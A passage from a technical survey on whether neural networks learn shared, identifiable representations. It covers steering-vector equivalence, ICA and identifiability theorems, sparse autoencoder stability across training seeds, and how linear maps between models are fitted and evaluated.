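| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| (1, 1) | 0.1 | 2.10 | 2.31 |

At h = (1, 0) the slope in the second direction is zero, so the vectors are equivalent under the linear approximation. They have nearly the same effect when α is small, but not when it is large or when the text changes. If F were h₁, they would be exactly equivalent.

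Exact equivalence seems unlikely in a transformer with RMSNorm. Even if every later matrix maps a direction to zero, adding that direction lengthens the vector, and the normalisation then shrinks all the other coordinates. The proposition also requires J to have a direction with a slope of exactly zero, which it need not have, because a language model has more tokens than dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that many slopes are small, which would make vectors that differ only along those directions nearly equivalent.

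In their experiments, they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the middle layer. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they computed a steering vector in the usual way from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added random directions perpendicular to it and scored the resulting text with pretrained classifiers. They measured differences with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible.

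With ten random directions per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Two independent samples of 100 scores from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average, so these differences are close to chance. A test with 50 directions gave averages between 0.08 and 0.29. Sentiment exceeded the threshold in both models, and politeness exceeded it in Llama.

They also compared each steering vector with the direction of greatest variance in the same activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d never exceeded about 0.25. This agreement is informative only if both vectors change the trait substantially compared with no steering, because two ineffective vectors would also have similar scores.

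In a test on different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on prompts like those used to compute the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the higher variance of the classifiers' scores. But d divides by the spread, so higher variance should normally make d smaller.

The random directions also affect the model's logits. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the logits by 43.7, and adding a perpendicular direction of the same length moved them by another 40.9. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that, across both models, shifts of this second kind were only 0.47 to 0.73 times the shift from replacing the steering vector with a random one. But a ratio of about 0.71 would appear even if every direction affected the logits equally, because replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a change √2 times as long as adding the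 perpendicular one. Qwen's ratios were all between 0.67 and 0.73, and Llama's were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of how many directions have no effect on the model's output is also indirect. They found that the activations for 200 prompts varied noticeably in only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, and in 116 to 139 of Qwen's 2,048. But a direction in which activations don't vary on ordinary text could still have a large effect when someone adds it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the same as those with no effect.

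The experiments therefore support only the narrower conclusion that many vectors change a trait score by similar amounts while affecting the rest of the output differently. This would be expected if the score depends on only a few directions, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to all of them. Researchers who compute a steering vector separately in each of two models may also get vectors that work equally well but do not correspond under the map between the representations. A low cosine similarity between a transferred vector and the second model's own vector therefore does not prove that the map is wrong.

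## From a shared space to the variables behind the data

Even if a linear map carries one model's representations onto another's without error, both models could hold the same mixture of the real variables, like the networks described earlier that learn (a + b, b) from pictures of a dot at position (a, b). To conclude that they represent the dot's actual coordinates, we need assumptions about how the pictures arose. Some assumptions are enough to recover the real variables up to a linear map, and stronger ones recover each variable separately. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide a practical test of the stronger results, because if sparsity fixes the axes, an SAE should find the same features in every training run.

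### Why independence alone is not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods for separating mixed signals. If two people speak in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices. ICA looks for weights that turn the recordings back into two statistically independent signals. It works if the original signals are independent and at most one of them has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

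Independent component analysis (ICA) cannot separate two Gaussian signals because their joint distribution has no preferred axes. Independent Gaussian variables u₁ and u₂ with variance 1 have the density exp(−(u₁² + u₂²)/2) / 2π, which depends only on the distance from the centre. A rotation by 45 degrees gives v₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and v₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2, which have the same joint density and are also independent. If u₁ and u₂ are instead independent and uniform between −1 and 1, their joint distribution fills a square. After the same rotation, v₁ reaches its maximum only at a corner of the square, where v₂ must be 0. The rotated variables therefore depend on each other, which lets ICA rule out the rotated axes.

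If the observations can be any nonlinear function of the hidden variables, even non-Gaussian variables can't be identified from the observations alone. Suppose an object's brightness and size are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. We can stretch each variable until it is Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and then undo the stretching.

| Brightness and size | Stretched to Gaussian | Rotated | Back on the original scale |
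| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.818, 0.818) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (1.81, 0) | (0.965, 0.500) |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (1.28, −1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.500, 0.965) |

The new variables are again independent and uniform, but each mixes brightness with size. The angle of rotation could also vary with the distance from the centre, so the true and false variables need not be linearly related at any stage. Hyvärinen and Pajunen established this kind of negative result in 1999. Zhou and Klindt (2026) cite them in *Complete or Sparse* to support the claim that a nonlinear network could, in principle, rearrange its information unintelligibly.

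Later theorems add assumptions to rule out such rearrangements, and Wu (2026) reviews several of them in *Beyond ICA*. Some require data from several known conditions, such as different time periods, with the hidden variables distributed differently in each. Standard versions need more than 2d conditions for d Gaussian variables. Others restrict the function that produces the data, for example by limiting which hidden variables influence which parts of the data. Wu's own theorem assumes that this function consists of finitely many affine pieces and that the hidden variables follow a mixture of Gaussians. Under some further assumptions, the data then determine both the function and the hidden distribution up to one affine map, without labels for the mixture components.

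### Recovering the variables up to a linear map

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* proves a result of this kind for ordinary classifiers. It assumes that the data arise as follows.

1. Each class c has a direction v_c, a vector of length 1 in d dimensions.
2. Each example has a hidden vector z, also of length 1, which clusters around its class direction. Its density is proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where a larger κ makes the cluster tighter.
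3. A fixed function g turns z into the observed data x, and never turns two different hidden vectors into the same data.

The differences between the class directions must span the whole space, which requires at least d + 1 classes. Under these assumptions, any continuous network f that reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy loss satisfies f(x) = Az for some matrix A, so it inverts the unknown function g up to a linear map.

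This follows from an argument we have already seen. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ exp(κ v_c′·z), where the sum runs over all classes c′.

This is the softmax formula with z as the embedding and κv_c as the unembedding, so we can treat the process that generated the data as a second model. A perfectly trained network makes the same predictions as this second model, and models that make the same predictions must have linearly related embeddings. Zhou and Klindt use this argument to prove a more general theorem, which doesn't require the hidden variables to lie on a sphere and assumes only that the log odds of the labels are linear in them.

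This assumption also determines which variables the theorem recovers. Suppose the hidden variable is the size of a cube, which we could describe by its side length or its volume. If the log odds of the labels are linear in the side length, a perfect classifier contains a linear function of the side length and not of the volume. The theorem finds the description in which the log odds are linear, if there is one, but doesn't show that this description is more fundamental.

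The labels do not have to be meaningful. A method called DIET gives every training picture its own label and trains the network to predict that label from the picture and its altered copies. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* proves that this task also recovers z up to a linear map. If the unembeddings have a fixed length, that map can only be a rotation or reflection with a uniform rescaling.

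The paper tested the theorem on artificial data with known hidden variables. The basic setting had five dimensions, 100 classes and κ = 10. The score was the R² of a linear map from the learned representation to the true variables, on new data.

| Setting | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Basic setting | 99.8% |
| 10 dimensions | 97.2% |
| 20 dimensions | 82.1% |
| 10 classes | 97.5% |
| Tighter clusters (κ = 50) | 65.5% |
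| Normal distribution around each class direction | 99.6% |
| Laplace distribution around each class direction | 85.4% |

The normal and Laplace distributions violate the assumptions, but the lowest score came from a setting that satisfies them. The theorem concerns perfect training on unlimited data, so it does not guarantee good recovery from the 1,000 samples in this experiment.

Further tests used mostly computer-generated pictures with known properties. Networks learned to classify the object in each picture, and linear functions then predicted the object's other properties from the network's representation. For object size in the Shapes3D dataset, predictions from the representation had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values, compared with 0.21 for predictions from the raw pixels. For horizontal position in the dSprites dataset, the correlation was also 0.99, but the raw pixels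 already gave 0.92.

These results are encouraging, but the theorem probably doesn't explain them. In dSprites, an object's position is independent of its shape, so the log odds of the shape don't depend on position. Under the more general theorem of Zhou and Klindt, the loss would allow the network to discard or distort position. The networks must have kept this information for another reason, such as their architecture or their large representations (512 dimensions).

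The last test used ImageNet photographs that human annotators had marked for properties such as unusual brightness. Linear functions predicted most properties better than chance from two trained classifiers. Some were also predictable from raw pixels or untrained networks. The paper acknowledges that the annotated properties are probably not the true hidden variables.

### What is known about next-token prediction

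A next-token predictor is a classifier with tokens as classes, so the general theorem applies if the log odds of the next token are linear in some set of hidden variables and the model is wide enough. The model needs at least as many dimensions as the effective complexity of the true process, which is the number of independent directions in which the hidden variables change the log odds. Zhou and Klindt prove that below this width, the best possible representation is generally a nonlinear function of the hidden variables.

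The proof considers the hidden states that a narrow linear encoder maps to zero, where the model must give every output the same probability. At the best solution, no small change to the embedding of a single input can lower the loss. For these hidden states, that condition generally holds only if all the unembeddings are equal. But a model with equal unembeddings ignores its input, and other linear models achieve a lower loss.

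Zhou and Klindt confirmed the threshold in an experiment with an effective complexity of 8. Nonlinear encoders beat linear ones at widths of 2, 4 and 6, and both reached almost zero error at 8 and 10. Nobody knows the effective complexity of natural text. If it exceeds the few thousand dimensions of a typical language model, the theorem predicts some nonlinear distortion.

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) has a theorem for next-token prediction, which concludes that a text's representation is a linear mixture of the concepts' log-posteriors (the logarithms of their probabilities given the text). Besides the diversity condition, the theorem assumes that the text almost completely determines the concepts. This is clearly false for most concepts when the text is a single word such as "The". The assumption also makes the conclusion delicate, because the log-posterior of a false value goes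 to minus infinity as certainty approaches 100%. Even where the theorem applies, the representation contains a mixture of degrees of belief about the concepts, which still have to be separated. According to Nelson and colleagues, *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) has a related result, in which a model of discrete concepts fitted to the last layer makes the whole system linearly identifiable.

Text also has hidden states that change from token to token. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) assumes that a finite-dimensional vector can summarise everything in a text that affects its continuation. Linear regression can then recover how this vector changes at each step, up to a change of coordinates. According to the paper, a model can predict tokens perfectly while its internal state drifts in directions the unembeddings are insensitive to. This drift matters for models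 that feed their internal states back into themselves instead of producing text at each step.

Some evidence goes beyond these theorems. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports on transformers trained on sequences generated by several independent hidden processes. The models learned to encode uncertainty about each process in a separate part of the representation. For three processes with three states each, this takes 6 dimensions, while a joint distribution over all 27 combinations takes 26. The models tended to learn the factored form even when they had enough dimensions for the joint one. Accurate prediction does not require the factored form, so training seems to favour representations that match the structure of the data, at least for simple artificial processes.

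### Using independence to fix the axes

If a network has learned (a + b, b), recovering a and b means undoing one unknown matrix. This is the microphone problem, which linear ICA was designed to solve. ICA usually starts by whitening the representation, which leaves only a rotation to find. Mixtures of independent variables tend to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA then searches for the axes along which the data are least Gaussian.

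For example, let u₁ and u₂ be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The average of u₁⁴ is 1, compared with 3 for a Gaussian variable with variance 1. The 45-degree mixture (u₁ + u₂)/√2 equals 0 half the time and ±√2 otherwise, so the average of its fourth power is 2. ICA can find the original axes because the average fourth power along them is furthest from 3.

Nelson and colleagues combine this method with their theorem about intermediate layers. Their Theorem 2 assumes that the representations from two training runs agree up to a linear map with error ε. After whitening and ICA, the representations agree up to the order and signs of the coordinates, with an error of at most Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ depend on the variances of the representation and on the ICA criterion. This agreement does not show that the shared axes correspond to anything outside the models.

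Theorem 3 adds assumptions about the world. The hidden variables must be independent and non-Gaussian, and the process that turns them into data must nearly preserve distances. The model must be an autoencoder that reconstructs its input perfectly, with a decoder that doesn't distort distances much. Whitening and ICA then approximately recover each hidden variable, up to order and sign.

Nelson and colleagues illustrate the condition on distances with a picture of a white square. Moving the square a little to the right changes a thin strip of pixels at each side. The strips have the same area wherever the square is, so equal steps in position produce equal changes in the picture. (This requires slightly blurred edges. With sharp edges, the distance between two pictures grows with the square root of the shift.) Equal steps in size don't produce equal changes, because a large square gains more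 pixels than a small one when both grow by the same amount. The theorem can still cover size if the range of sizes is limited.

The effect on pretrained models was moderate. Nelson and colleagues compared ICA with the best rigid map. They fitted the rigid map on pairs of representations of the same inputs, whereas ICA finds each model's axes without such pairs. The last column shows how much ICA closed the gap between the best permutation and the best rigid map.

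| Pair of models | Permutation | ICA | Rigid map | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 1 | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 2 | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 40% |

The improvement was smallest for the language model, where ICA found only partly matching axes in the two copies.

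To test whether ICA finds the true variables, Nelson and colleagues trained autoencoders on four sets of pictures with known properties. They scored modularity (whether each learned coordinate encodes only one true variable), explicitness (whether the coordinates contain all the information about the variables) and compactness (whether each variable appears in only one coordinate). β-VAE and β-TCVAE are autoencoders trained with penalties that encourage separate variables.

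| Method | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

ICA greatly improved modularity, but the specialised methods were still better at keeping each variable in one coordinate. The comparison shows the best case for every method, because the experimenters used the true variables to choose the training settings, which is impossible when those variables are unknown.

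Nelson and colleagues used a large masked autoencoder's representations of microscope images of cells to predict whether researchers had disabled a given gene, and tested the predictions on batches of cells not used for training. The classifier built decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, so its performance depends on the choice of axes. For the gene MTOR, its score (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.663 with the original coordinates, 0.690 after whitening and 0.705 after ICA. As a control, a random rotation of the whitened coordinates gave 0.679. The ICA axes were therefore somewhat more useful than arbitrary ones, although this does not show that they match individual biological variables.

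### Using sparsity to fix the axes

Sparsity is an alternative to independence. A variable is sparse if it is zero most of the time, as a variable for the concept "volcano" would be in ordinary text. Zhou and Klindt prove two results based on sparsity.

In one of them, the network's activations cannot be negative, and training penalizes large activations. The hidden variables are also non-negative and follow exponential distributions within each class, so small values are more common than large ones. If the network has exactly as many neurons as there are hidden variables, each neuron in the best solution encodes a single variable.

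For example, let a and b be independent, each with mean 1 and variance 1. The average of a² + b² is 4, of which 2 comes from the variances and 2 from the squared means. The mixture (a + b, b) has a total variance of 3 and squared means of 4 + 1 = 5. The theorem compares representations with the same total variance, so we multiply both figures by 2/3 to get 2 and 3.33. Mixing therefore raises the average from 4 to 5.33, because the means of non-negative variables add up. If the activations could be negative, the network could avoid this increase by subtracting variables from each other.

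In simulations, networks recovered the hidden variables up to a linear map whether or not their outputs could be negative. Individual neurons matched individual variables only when the data were sparse and non-negative and the networks' outputs could not be negative. The match was much worse when the hidden variables could take negative values.

The second result is closer to the SAE setting because it allows more hidden variables than dimensions. The labels depend on the n hidden variables only through a smaller number of linear combinations, A\*z, and at most k variables are nonzero at once. The spark of A\*, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, must be greater than 2k. Two different hidden vectors then never give the same A\*z, because their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and A\* cannot map it to zero. According to the theorem, the matrix A learned by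 a perfect classifier keeps this property.

For example, suppose three variables contribute along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If only one variable is active at a time, the representation (2, 2) must come from the third variable with the value 2. If two can be active, (3, 1) could be 3×(1, 0) + 1×(0, 1) or 2×(1, 0) + 1×(1, 1), and the representation alone doesn't determine which is right.

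The theorem guarantees a unique answer once A is known, but an SAE must also learn the directions. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, a sparse decoder trained with the true variables recovered them almost perfectly. Unsupervised dictionary learning, which is more like an SAE, reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when only one was active at a time, and did worse when more were active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two features are almost never active together, and only if no two feature directions have a positive dot product. SAEs for language models, however, often have dozens of active features per token.

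These theorems make quite different assumptions about the world.

| Result | Hidden variables | How they produce the data or labels | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* | Clustered on a sphere | Any function that never merges two hidden vectors | A linear map |
| Nelson and colleagues, with ICA | Independent and non-Gaussian | A function that nearly preserves distances | Order and sign, with a small error |
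| Zhou and Klindt, non-negative activations | Non-negative, with exponential distributions in each class | Log odds of the labels are linear in the variables | Order and scale |
| Zhou and Klindt, sparse recovery | At most k active at once | Labels depend on a few linear combinations of the variables | The directions, which a separate method must learn |

Independence is hard to defend for text, since a text in French is more likely than others to mention Paris. Sparsity seems more plausible for specific concepts, but properties such as tense and formality are present in almost every sentence. The theorems cannot simply be combined. The variables in the cross-entropy theorem lie on a sphere, so when one coordinate is close to 1, the others must be close to 0. This violates the independence that ICA requires. Zhou and Klindt point out that hidden variables on a sphere are also incompatible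 with sparsity.

### Sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds

If real features were sparse enough for an SAE to identify them, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained the SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs to be as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions.

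Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. Many features that appeared in only one SAE still had clear interpretations, so a single training run misses interpretable features that another would find.

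Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the shape of the loss function, which has many local optima. Identifiability theorems describe the best possible solution, so the result does not refute them, but it shows that ordinary SAE training does not achieve the uniqueness they guarantee.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, later found that much of the disagreement is about how to divide up shared parts of the space. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. These SAEs had about 16,000 features each, and the researchers matched features using only decoder directions, so the figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose.

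Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features, a ratio chosen to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Unstable features more often responded to surface patterns such as word fragments, while stable ones more often matched phrases or grammatical roles.

The unstable features of different SAEs also occupied similar subspaces. One SAE's unstable features effectively spanned 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable features, and the main directions of this subspace also described the unstable features of other SAEs well. In GPT-2, the subspace still covers more than 450 of 768 dimensions, so the finding only somewhat narrows down where unstable features lie.

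Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, placed 20 of the features in a single plane, and made eight features active at a time. SAEs recovered the other 80 features reliably, but a feature learned in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. A possible reason is that, with eight active features, the sparse-recovery theorem requires every set of 16 features to be linearly independent, and any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. The SAEs could identify the plane but not the individual directions in it. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

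Stability also depends on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations, ReLU SAEs use a penalty to keep activations small, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature.

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
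| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

More training did not remove the instability of TopK SAEs. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues produced a more stable SAE by collecting the features that recurred most often across several SAEs, using them to start a new one, and training it briefly. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as a standard SAE.

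### Proposals for identifiable sparse autoencoders

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, look for conditions under which separate SAE trainings must agree. They first prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee agreement, because for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different features on some inputs. The two ways of writing (3, 1) above show the difficulty, since both use the same three directions and reconstruct the vector exactly.

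The main theorem therefore requires features that occur together to be sufficiently distinct. For any two inputs, the dictionary must nearly preserve the length of every combination of the features active on either input, which is roughly true if the features' directions are almost perpendicular. The features must also occur in varied combinations, and the reconstruction error must be small. Two SAEs that meet these conditions have almost the same dictionary and activate almost the same features, up to order and sign. Their disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

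To come closer to these conditions, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello made three cumulative changes to a TopK SAE. They allowed negative activations, so one feature can cover two opposite directions. They also penalised features that overlap too much and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer five times. The table shows the overlap between the active features of two SAEs, where 1 means they activate the same features on every input.

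| SAE | Overlap, artificial data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| With negative activations | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

The full version was almost perfectly stable on artificial data. On Pythia-160M it had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest stability, and it was the least stable on an image model too. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello conclude that the remaining obstacle is optimisation. Another possible explanation is that a language model's activations are not sparse sums of any fixed set of directions, whereas the artificial data was generated from a dictionary of 4,096 directions. In that case, better optimisation might not lead to a unique answer.

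### Why agreement between seeds is not proof

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello describe agreement between training runs as a prerequisite for finding a model's true features. If two SAEs learn incompatible features from the same activations, at least one set must be wrong or incomplete. But two SAEs can also learn the same wrong features, because they have the same objective and biases.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, is a simple example. If a and b are independent with variance 1 and a network has learned (a + b, b), the first component is 0.85a + 1.38b and the second is −0.53a + 0.32b. The analysis normally gives these same two components on every run, but neither of them is a or b.

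Sparsity can also produce errors of this kind. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" along separate directions, and the two often occur together. An SAE limited to a few active features can use one feature instead of two by learning a combined feature for "blue square". If this lowers the loss, SAEs trained from every seed may learn it. Paulo and Belrose discuss a similar effect that other researchers found in real SAEs, in which a feature for words starting with L failed to activate on "lion" because a more specific feature activated instead.

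The choice of method can also create agreement. The ReLU SAEs tested by Gerasimov and colleagues were the most stable but explained the least variance, so a researcher who selected for stability alone would choose the SAEs with the poorest reconstruction. Other researchers had matched features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, but every SAE in the public collection they used had started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the matches probably depended on this.

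Clear interpretations do not settle the question either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Few of the SAEs' features were stable, but they could still score highly on automatic tests of interpretability. The low stability exposed this failure, so stability is a useful additional check.

Agreement between different models is stronger evidence than agreement between seeds, because different models share fewer biases. Zhou and Klindt compared four image classifiers and found, in all 12 comparisons, that the more interpretable neurons in one network tended to have closer counterparts in the other. The trend was weaker in language models, and in recordings from two macaques the correlations were small (0.16 and 0.14) and not statistically significant. The image classifier result is consistent with the most interpretable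 neurons encoding real variables, but neurons that respond to simple, conspicuous patterns would also be easy to interpret and common to many networks. Zhou and Klindt call the existence of a true sparse process behind the data "perhaps a philosophical question".

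## How a map is fitted and scored

The theorems so far concern maps that exist in principle, but in practice a researcher must estimate a map between two models from a finite list of inputs. A good score is informative only if the map is simple, the test inputs were not used to fit it, and unrelated representations would have scored worse.

### Why the map must be simple

Some function always maps one language model's representations to another's. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that a transformer language model with random initial weights almost surely gives every prompt a different final vector at its last token, and that training by gradient descent preserves this property.

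The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the weights. If the activation functions are smooth enough, as the commonly used GELU is, this function is analytic, which means that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Some weights give the two prompts different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere, and randomly drawn weights also give them different vectors with probability one. This remains true after training, because a step of gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into a set with none. A model can break this rule, for example by giving two tokens the same input vector, but someone would have to build it that way on purpose. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

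For two such models, each vector in the first belongs to one prompt, and that prompt has one vector in the second. A function can therefore map the first model's vectors to the second's without error by looking up each vector's prompt. This would work equally well if one of the models were untrained, so the function's existence is not evidence of what the models have learned.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found the same problem in studies that match a network to an algorithm. Such studies replace part of a network's activations with the values from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map between activations and the algorithm's variables can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. In their experiments,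 flexible maps reached a perfect score on language models with random weights, even though those models cannot do the task, which was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map gave information about the model that the existence of a map did not.

Linear maps are the usual compromise, but they are a convention. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), some neuroscientists think arbitrary linear maps are too permissive. Linear maps can also be too strict, since small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have learned clearly nonlinear representations. So if a linear map fails, the second model may still contain the information.

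A practical argument for linear maps is that they need less data. Lähner and Moeller, in *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, connected the encoder of one image autoencoder to the decoder of another and measured the reconstruction error on new images of handwritten digits. The table shows their results for 50-dimensional representations, where the original autoencoder had an error of 0.476. The nonlinear map was a small three-layer network, and the table gives the best result from its three sizes.

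| Data used to fit the map | Rigid map | Linear map | Nonlinear map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole training set | 0.536 | 0.485 | 0.486 |
| 200 images | 0.542 | 0.490 | 0.639 |
| 100 images | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.673 |

The nonlinear map can approximate a linear one, yet it did much worse than the linear map when data were scarce. It did better only when the representations had 2 or 10 dimensions and the whole training set was used.

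### Why only held-out error counts

A linear map can fit any targets if there are few enough prompts. Suppose two prompts have the representations (1, 2) and (3, 1) in one model, and we invent the targets (10, 0) and (0, 5). The matrix with rows (−2, 6) and (2, −1) maps both prompts exactly to their targets. It maps a third prompt at (2, 2) to (8, 2), but the fit gives us no reason to believe this prediction.

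Fitting a linear map to n prompts gives n equations for each output coordinate, with d unknown weights, one per input coordinate. If the n representations are linearly independent, which is possible only when n is at most d, the equations have a solution for any targets. Adding a constant term allows an exact fit to one more prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's representations have 4,096 coordinates, so a linear map could send its representations of 4,096 prompts to 4,096 lists of random numbers without error.

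With more prompts than dimensions, the fit is no longer exact, but it can still be misleading. Least squares projects the n target values onto a d-dimensional subspace, which contains on average a fraction d/n of a random target's squared length. This fraction is the R² on the data used for fitting. On new prompts, the same map does worse than always predicting the average. For unrelated Gaussian vectors and d = 4,096, the expected R² values are roughly as follows.

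| Prompts used for fitting | R² on the same prompts | R² on new prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,120 | 0.80 | −4.0 |
| 8,192 | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| 40,960 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

Only the last column shows that the two models have nothing in common. The new prompts should also come from different texts, because neighbouring tokens in one text often have similar vectors.

This problem appeared in the first work on such maps. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) predicted how a simple description of an image's edges changes when the image rotates. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted the map, a matrix with about a million entries, on 1,000 images. Plain least squares overfitted badly. A penalty on large weights helped, and allowing only five nonzero weights per output coordinate helped more. An exact map exists for a rotation by 180 degrees,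 but only the sparse method found it.

### Direct matching

Direct matching fits the map to the receiver's own activations. It first subtracts each model's average representation, then puts the remaining vectors in two matrices, S for the sender and R for the receiver, with one row per input. The map is a matrix M chosen to make SM close to R. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) lists several versions with exact solutions, and the table adds ridge regression.

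| Method | What it minimises | Solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares | ‖SM − R‖² | S⁺R, where S⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of S |
| Ridge regression | ‖SM − R‖² + λ‖M‖² | (SᵀS + λI)⁻¹SᵀR |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | ‖SM − R‖² among rotations and reflections | UVᵀ, from the singular value decomposition SᵀR = UDVᵀ |
| Reduced-rank regression | ‖SM − R‖² among matrices of rank at most k | The least-squares solution, projected onto the k main directions of its predictions |

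When several matrices fit equally well, the pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest entries overall. Ridge regression shrinks the entries, which worsens the fit to the training data but usually reduces error on new inputs when data are limited.

For example, let four inputs have the sender representations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the receiver representations (0, 3), (0, −3), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The receiver's representations are the sender's rotated by 90 degrees, with one axis then tripled.

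| Method | (1, 0) goes to | (0, 1) goes to | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares | (0, 3) | (−1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 2 | (0, 1.5) | (−0.5, 0) | 0.75 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Procrustes with uniform rescaling | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 0.80 |

The uneven stretch alone causes the gap between the last row and the first. Comparing rigid and linear fits on new data therefore gives some idea of how far two models share angles as well as a linear space.

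### Task-loss matching

In model stitching, the sender's early layers feed the receiver's late layers through the map. Task-loss matching keeps both networks frozen and trains the map T by gradient descent to minimise the average of

Loss(late(T(early(x))), y).

Here y can be the correct label or the receiver's own output for x. Csiszárik and colleagues found that both choices gave highly correlated results. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that the two choices can behave differently. T applies the same matrix at every position of the image in a convolutional network, and to every token in a transformer.

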